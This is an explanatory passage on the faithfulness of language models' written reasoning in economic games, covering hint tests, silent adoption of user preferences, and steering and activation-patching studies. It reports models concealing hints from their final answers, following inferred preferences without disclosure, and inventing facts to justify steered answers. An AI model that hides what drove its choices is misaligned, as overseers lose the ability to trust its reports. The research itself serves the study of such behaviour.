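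The order in which the model settled its belief and its action is most relevant to proposers in the ultimatum game and senders in the trust game, who also have to predict what another player will do. A model playing a dictator or a receiver has to decide how much to value the other player's money, and the prisoner's dilemma experiment did not track that kind of decision.

Amounts also need a finer measure than a choice between two actions, because a test that counts only reversals would miss the effect of a sentence that moves an offer from $50 to $45. The models in the editing experiments on the prisoner's dilemma and on speaking up had 14 and 8 billion parameters, and larger models may depend on their written reasoning to a different degree. Researchers can't run the same edits on many leading models, because the providers withhold the full reasoning text.

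When a model's written reasoning is available, a researcher can test a stated reason for an offer by changing the forecast it relies on. Suppose a proposer splitting $100 writes that responders accept $40 three times in four, so offering $40 would earn it $45 on average, and it therefore offers $50. The researcher changes "three times in four" to "nine times in ten", removes the calculation and the offer, and lets the model continue. Offering $40 would now earn $54 on average, so a model that relied on the forecast should lower its offer to $40. Merely disturbing the text would tend to push the offer towards the model's default split, which is usually near half, so a fall to $40 would be good evidence that the forecast mattered.

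A researcher can also replace the fairness rule the model stated for a gift or return with a different one. In a dictator game that multiplies the gift by four, replacing "half of the pot each" with "the same final payoff" should lower the gift from $50 to $20. In a trust game where both players start with 12 points and the sender passes on 8, replacing "repay the transfer" with "equalise our payoffs" should raise the return from 8 points to 16. If the amounts don't change, the model's choice did not depend on the rule it stated.

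## Influences on the choice that the explanation leaves out

A model's choice can depend both on the reason it states and on something it never mentions. Suppose a model gives $50 in a dictator game, but only $30 when the prompt adds that the last participant gave $25. It explains the $30 by writing that the recipient should get a reasonable share. That may be one of its reasons, but the explanation omits the remark about the last participant, which accounts for the $20 difference.

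To find an influence that the explanation leaves out, researchers have to change the prompt or the activity inside the model. Editing the explanation can't reveal the influence, because the text doesn't mention it.

### Planting a cue

The standard test adds a cue that should not matter. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again in a fresh conversation with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. The hint usually points to a wrong answer, so that a model which switches to C is unlikely to have got there by working on the question. The researcher then checks whether the text of each switched answer admits the hint's influence:

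acknowledgement rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all switched answers

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which Turpin and colleagues arranged the options so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but the models' written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such influences about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

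Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The text hints led the models to switch their answers in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, found that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier rate, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints.

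The rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young also scored the same answers with a keyword search, then had a panel of three other models judge the answers that contained no keyword.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data tags contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
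| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap between the keyword search and the judge is largest for the hint about what a professor believes. The search counts any mention of the professor's belief, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Many models probably mentioned the professor and then presented the answer as the result of their own analysis.

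It also matters whether a reader sees a model's reasoning or only its final answer. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases in their reasoning and about 28.6% in their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of cases in its reasoning and never in its final answers. Young interprets this difference as suppression, although final answers to multiple-choice questions are often short and omit most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who sees only a model's reply to an economic game may miss an influence that appears in the hidden reasoning.

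In Mehta's *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), 11 models mentioned a hint in only 20.7% of ordinary trials. This is lower than Young's rates but can't be compared with them, because it counts every trial, including those in which the hint changed nothing. When Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, the models answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the models could reread the hint, which was in the same conversation, so a yes doesn't show that it played any part in the first answer.

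Asking for disclosure in advance can produce false reports. When the instructions told models to look for hints and report them, they did so in every trial that contained one, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. A model that always reported an influence would get a perfect acknowledgement rate, but its reports wouldn't show whether an influence was present.

### Mentioning a cue and deciding to follow it

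Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used a stricter criterion. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, for instance that the user was egalitarian or elitist, and asked about an issue on which those preferences bear. A judge then checked whether the written reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. Mentioning the preference was not enough. The share of all answers that followed a preference silently is

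silent adoption = F × (1 − V)

where F is the share of answers that fit the preference and V is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision. If half of the answers fit and 60% of those state the decision, silent adoption is 20%.

The models were less likely to disclose preferences that they had to infer from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than preferences summarised in plain words. They were also less likely to disclose preferences when the same text came through a software tool instead of the user's message. Both differences held for all 15 models. The second difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B.

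In some of the cases where the explanation doesn't mention the preference, the answer may have matched it by coincidence. Only 43 to 58% of the answers matched the preference, and each scenario appeared with cues for both sides, so a model that always favoured the same side would match about half the time. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without a cue.

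The result matters for models that bargain on someone's behalf. A model that has read a user's emails might infer that the user likes equal splits, recommend an offer of $50, and justify it only by the risk of rejection. An observer who believed this explanation would expect the model to recommend a lower offer if the responder could no longer refuse.

A model can also name an influence in its explanation and still be swayed by it. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), passive exposure to positive or negative context reversed the action that each of eight models usually chose. Each model took the less cautious option in at most 39.8% of cases on average after negative exposure, and in at least 58.9% after positive exposure. In the reasoning examined in the study, models noted the limits of this evidence and then relied on it anyway. Such an explanation discloses the influence, but a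 reader might wrongly conclude from the caveat that the model had set the evidence aside.

### Is silence unfaithful or only incomplete?

No explanation lists everything that affected a choice, so researchers disagree about what silence shows. Barez and colleagues require four things of a faithful explanation:

- Causal relevance: changing a stated step would change the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer really depends on the stated reasoning.
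- Completeness: the explanation includes every factor that was critical to the answer.
- Soundness: the reasoning follows the appropriate standards, such as those of logic.

The last of these is debatable, because a bad reason can still be the real one, as Barez and colleagues themselves allow.

Most disputes about hints are about how complete an explanation must be. Barez and colleagues don't require it to record every internal step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it partly used something like a memorised table of approximate sums, but it described the method taught in school. Barez and colleagues list such shortcuts among the cases where an explanation can lose detail without being false. But they consider an explanation actively misleading if it omits a hint that decided the answer, because it then presents a process that did not produce that answer. They also acknowledge Zaman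 and Srivastava's warning that tests using hints can overstate unfaithfulness.

When the choice is an amount of money, much of the disagreement goes away once the question is specific. In the example with the last participant, the appeal to a reasonable share may correctly explain why the model gave anything, but not why it gave $30 instead of the $50 it would otherwise have given. A reader who relied on that explanation would expect the same $30 without the remark, and would be $20 off. If the remark had moved the gift by only $1, leaving it out would hardly matter. Multiple-choice tests can't distinguish large effects from small ones in this way because they count only switches from one answer to another, whereas a dictator game shows how far the unmentioned influence moved the gift.

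### Position and a useless extra option

Incidental features of a prompt, such as the order of the options, affect models' economic choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, published in July 2026, 12 models chose between investments described by their expected return and risk, and answered with a single letter. To measure the effect of position, the researchers offered the same investment as both option A and option B. A model with no position bias would pick each letter half the time. Llama 3.1 8B came closest, with an average split of about 58 to 42, while Gemma 4 31B and Claude 4.6 Sonnet put nearly all their probability on one letter.

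The researchers also added a third investment with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others. It gives no reason to change one's mind about A and B, so the odds between them should stay the same. If the odds change by a factor of k in either direction, the study's index is

2 / (1 + k)

which is 1 when nothing changes. The average index was 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to a change in the odds of about 17%. It was 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, which corresponds to a factor of about 15.

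A factor of 15 in the odds matters only when the model is close to indifferent. It would turn even odds into a 94% preference, but it would reduce a preference of 1,000 to 1 only to about 67 to 1, so the model would still almost always choose the same investment. This is why the models could rank investments consistently, and always favour one that was better on both counts, even though the strength of their preferences depended on the menu.

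These were choices between investments, and the models gave no explanations. The study therefore covers only half of the omission test, the half that establishes an influence. To run both halves on a split, a researcher could offer a dictator these options:

| Option | Dictator keeps | Recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | $50 | $50 |
| B | $70 | $30 |
| C | $45 | $25 |

Both players do worse under C than under A or B, so neither fairness nor money gives a reason for C to affect the choice between A and B. Suppose a model usually picks A when C is absent and B when C is present. If it writes that it chose B because it values its own earnings, its explanation leaves out the effect of adding C. The test would also need to present the options in every order, since adding C can change the positions of A and B.

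### The features behind a gift

An influence can also be internal to the model, with no corresponding text in the prompt for a researcher to delete. The idea of exploitation that the model did not write down in the prisoner's dilemma may be one such influence, although the researchers did not test whether it changed the model's actions. Zhang and colleagues did test whether internal influences changed what Llama-3.1-8B gave in the dictator game.

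Llama processes text in 32 layers. In each layer, its activity at a given token is a long list of numbers in which many signals overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that rewrites this list as a sum of features, each a fixed pattern of numbers that can be more or less active. The set of features is very large, but only a few are active at once (hence "sparse"), which makes it easier to work out what each one responds to.

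Zhang and colleagues looked for features related to generosity by changing one word of the prompt. They told Llama that it was either "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker". Llama gave away 46.4% by default, 49.1% with the generous persona and 22.1% with the selfish one. The selfish persona therefore lowered the share by about 24 points, while the generous one raised it by less than 3.

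To calculate these percentages, the researchers took the valid amounts among the ten most likely next tokens and averaged them, weighting each by its probability. They then selected the 2,048 features, or 0.024% of the total, that differed most between the two personas and did so in the same direction across nine pairs of prompts with varied wording and sums.

A feature that differs between generous and selfish prompts might still have no effect on the gift. Activation patching tests this by copying activity from one run of the model into another. The researchers ran Llama with the generous prompt but set only selected features to their values under the selfish prompt. One group of 328 features, which were relatively more active on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, lowered the gift by 10.3 points, more than a third of the 27-point difference between the personas. A group associated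 with quick judgements lowered it by 1.0 point, and a random group of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6. Copying values in the other direction raised the selfish persona's gifts.

Steering does not need a second run to copy from. The researchers combined the differences between the generous and selfish prompts into one pattern, called a steering vector, and added it to Llama's activity as it answered a neutral prompt:

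new activity = old activity + α × steering vector

A positive α steers the model towards the generous pattern and a negative one towards the selfish pattern. In the dictator game, positive values moved gifts towards half and negative values moved them towards zero. The vector also worked in games that the researchers had not used to build it. In a trust game, Llama sent the other player 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with α at 1 and 2.8% with α at −1. Steering hardly changed its answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so the vector does not shift all numbers. This check is fairly easy to pass, though, because the puzzles have correct answers and a decision about how to split money does not.

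These features influence how much Llama gives, but it is less clear that they represent fairness. To label them, the researchers looked at which words each feature made more likely and matched those words against a list. The fairness list includes "fair" and "equal", but also "50", "half" and "middle". A feature that only makes the answer "50" more likely would therefore count as a fairness feature, even if it came from a tendency to divide numbers in half.

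The trust game results are also hard to explain by a preference for equal outcomes. A sender with $100 can equalize the outcomes by sending $25, which triples to $75 and leaves both players with $75. With positive steering, Llama sent $43.20 on average, which would leave it with $56.80 and the receiver with $129.60 before any return. Unless Llama expected the receiver to return much of this money, the vector made it send far more than equality required.

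Simple generosity doesn't explain every result either. Llama set a higher minimum offer as the responder in the ultimatum game when it was steered in the generous direction, but someone who cares more about the other player should accept less. The higher minimum could reflect a stronger objection to unequal splits, or the steering could again be pushing the model towards the answer "50".

### What the default split can support

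Llama's default split of 46.4% came from a single token. The prompt allowed no other text, and this version of Llama does not reason in writing before it answers, so no written reason can have produced the split. If the same model gives $50 in another conversation and writes that equal shares are fair, it probably would have given about half without writing that.

The model's explanation could still be true. Features that favour equality could make the model more likely to answer 50 when prompted for a number and more likely to mention fairness when prompted for a reason. The gift and the explanation would then have the same cause, and the explanation would describe that cause correctly without having contributed to the gift. People who decide quickly and explain their decision later can be accurate in the same way.

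If Llama had learned to split amounts in half and to cite fairness when it does, it would produce the same default split. Either way, a near-even gift from Llama is not evidence that its written reasoning caused the choice.

Models also don't always split the money nearly evenly by default. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) asked Qwen 2.5-7B for a decision and a brief justification, and it gave away an average of only $15 out of $100. The model and the prompt both differ from those in the Llama study, so the difference in giving can't be attributed to the request for a justification.

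### Steering the gift and reading the reasons

If features related to fairness drive both the gift and the explanation, changing the features should change both. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test this because they collected no reasons. Sun and Zhang come closest to testing it, though they didn't use a sparse autoencoder. They had Qwen answer 50 moral dilemmas, with instructions to be altruistic or not, and subtracted its average activity in the non-altruistic answers from that in the altruistic ones. Adding the difference to the model's activity with a strength of 3 raised its average gift in the dictator game from $15 to $55.

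The justifications changed too. The table shows how often two words appeared per reply in the dictator game.

| Steering strength | "utility" | "kind" |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.1 |

The model's words and the amounts it gave did not always change together. Negative steering beyond −2 made the model give more in the dictator and ultimatum games, even though it was meant to suppress altruism and the model often talked about utility at −3. In a game about compensating someone for a past loss, increasing the strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism score a judge gave the replies but raised the payment by only half. In a trust game with a past betrayal, a separate vector for forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving but send less, often about $30, which it described as a careful way to rebuild confidence.

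Even where reasons and gifts changed together, the model may have written the reason to suit the amount, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasons were accurate. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found small models doing this when they answered yes-or-no questions. On most tasks, the researchers could predict the answer from the model's activity before it wrote any reasoning. Steering that activity often reversed the answer, and more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions did. The model then sometimes supported the new answer with invented facts, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and sometimes stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

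Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got similar results for decisions about whether to use a software tool. Steering reversed up to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available set the volume. Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music, but when steered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports that, after an edit to their internal activity, models also defended a false account of what the user had asked for, and compares this with choice blindness in people.

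Nothing in the game contradicts "I wanted to be kind" as a reason for giving $55, so that justification is harder to check than an invented fact about Messi.

Steering may also change a model's wording directly, so a change in its stated reasons can be a change of style. Sun and Zhang built their vector from whole written answers, so it probably contains some of the vocabulary of altruism as well as whatever makes a model give. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) gives an example of a related side effect, in which a model explained its choice of holiday before steering but only stated its preference afterwards.

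To separate these possibilities, a researcher would have to steer the choice and the explanation independently. An ultimatum game suits this test because either fairness or the risk of rejection can explain an offer of $50, so the explanation can change while the amount stays the same.

| Condition | Choice | Explanation | What a change in the reasons would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steered | Not steered | The model infers its reasons from the amount |
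| 2 | Fixed at $50 | Steered | The features affect the reasons directly |
| 3 | Steered | Steered | Either of the above |

Sun and Zhang ran only the last condition. In the first condition, switching off the steering after the model names an amount would not be enough, because later tokens also use stored activity from the earlier, steered tokens. The researcher would have to copy the amount into a fresh run and ask for the explanation there. If the amounts changed in the third condition but the reasons stayed the same, the features would be an influence that the explanation leaves out. Each condition would also need a comparison with random vectors of the same size.

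No published study appears to have done this with Llama's altruism features. Even a clear result in the second condition would not show whether the model uses the reason it gives or only writes about it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) addresses a similar question. The researchers trained models to keep a running record as they applied a series of operations, then changed one recorded value inside the model and checked whether the next operation used the new value. An edit that only pushed the model towards a particular output would fail that check.

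Changing the multiplier in a dictator game can test whether steering has made a model adopt equal payoffs as its rule. A model that follows this rule with $100 to divide should give $80 when the gift is multiplied by 0.25 and $20 when it is multiplied by 4. Zhang and colleagues found that positive steering raised Llama's gifts with both multipliers, which looks more like a general push to give. If steering raised Llama's gift above $20 with the multiplier of 4, and Llama said it wanted equal payoffs, that explanation would be wrong even if its wording closely tracked the steering.
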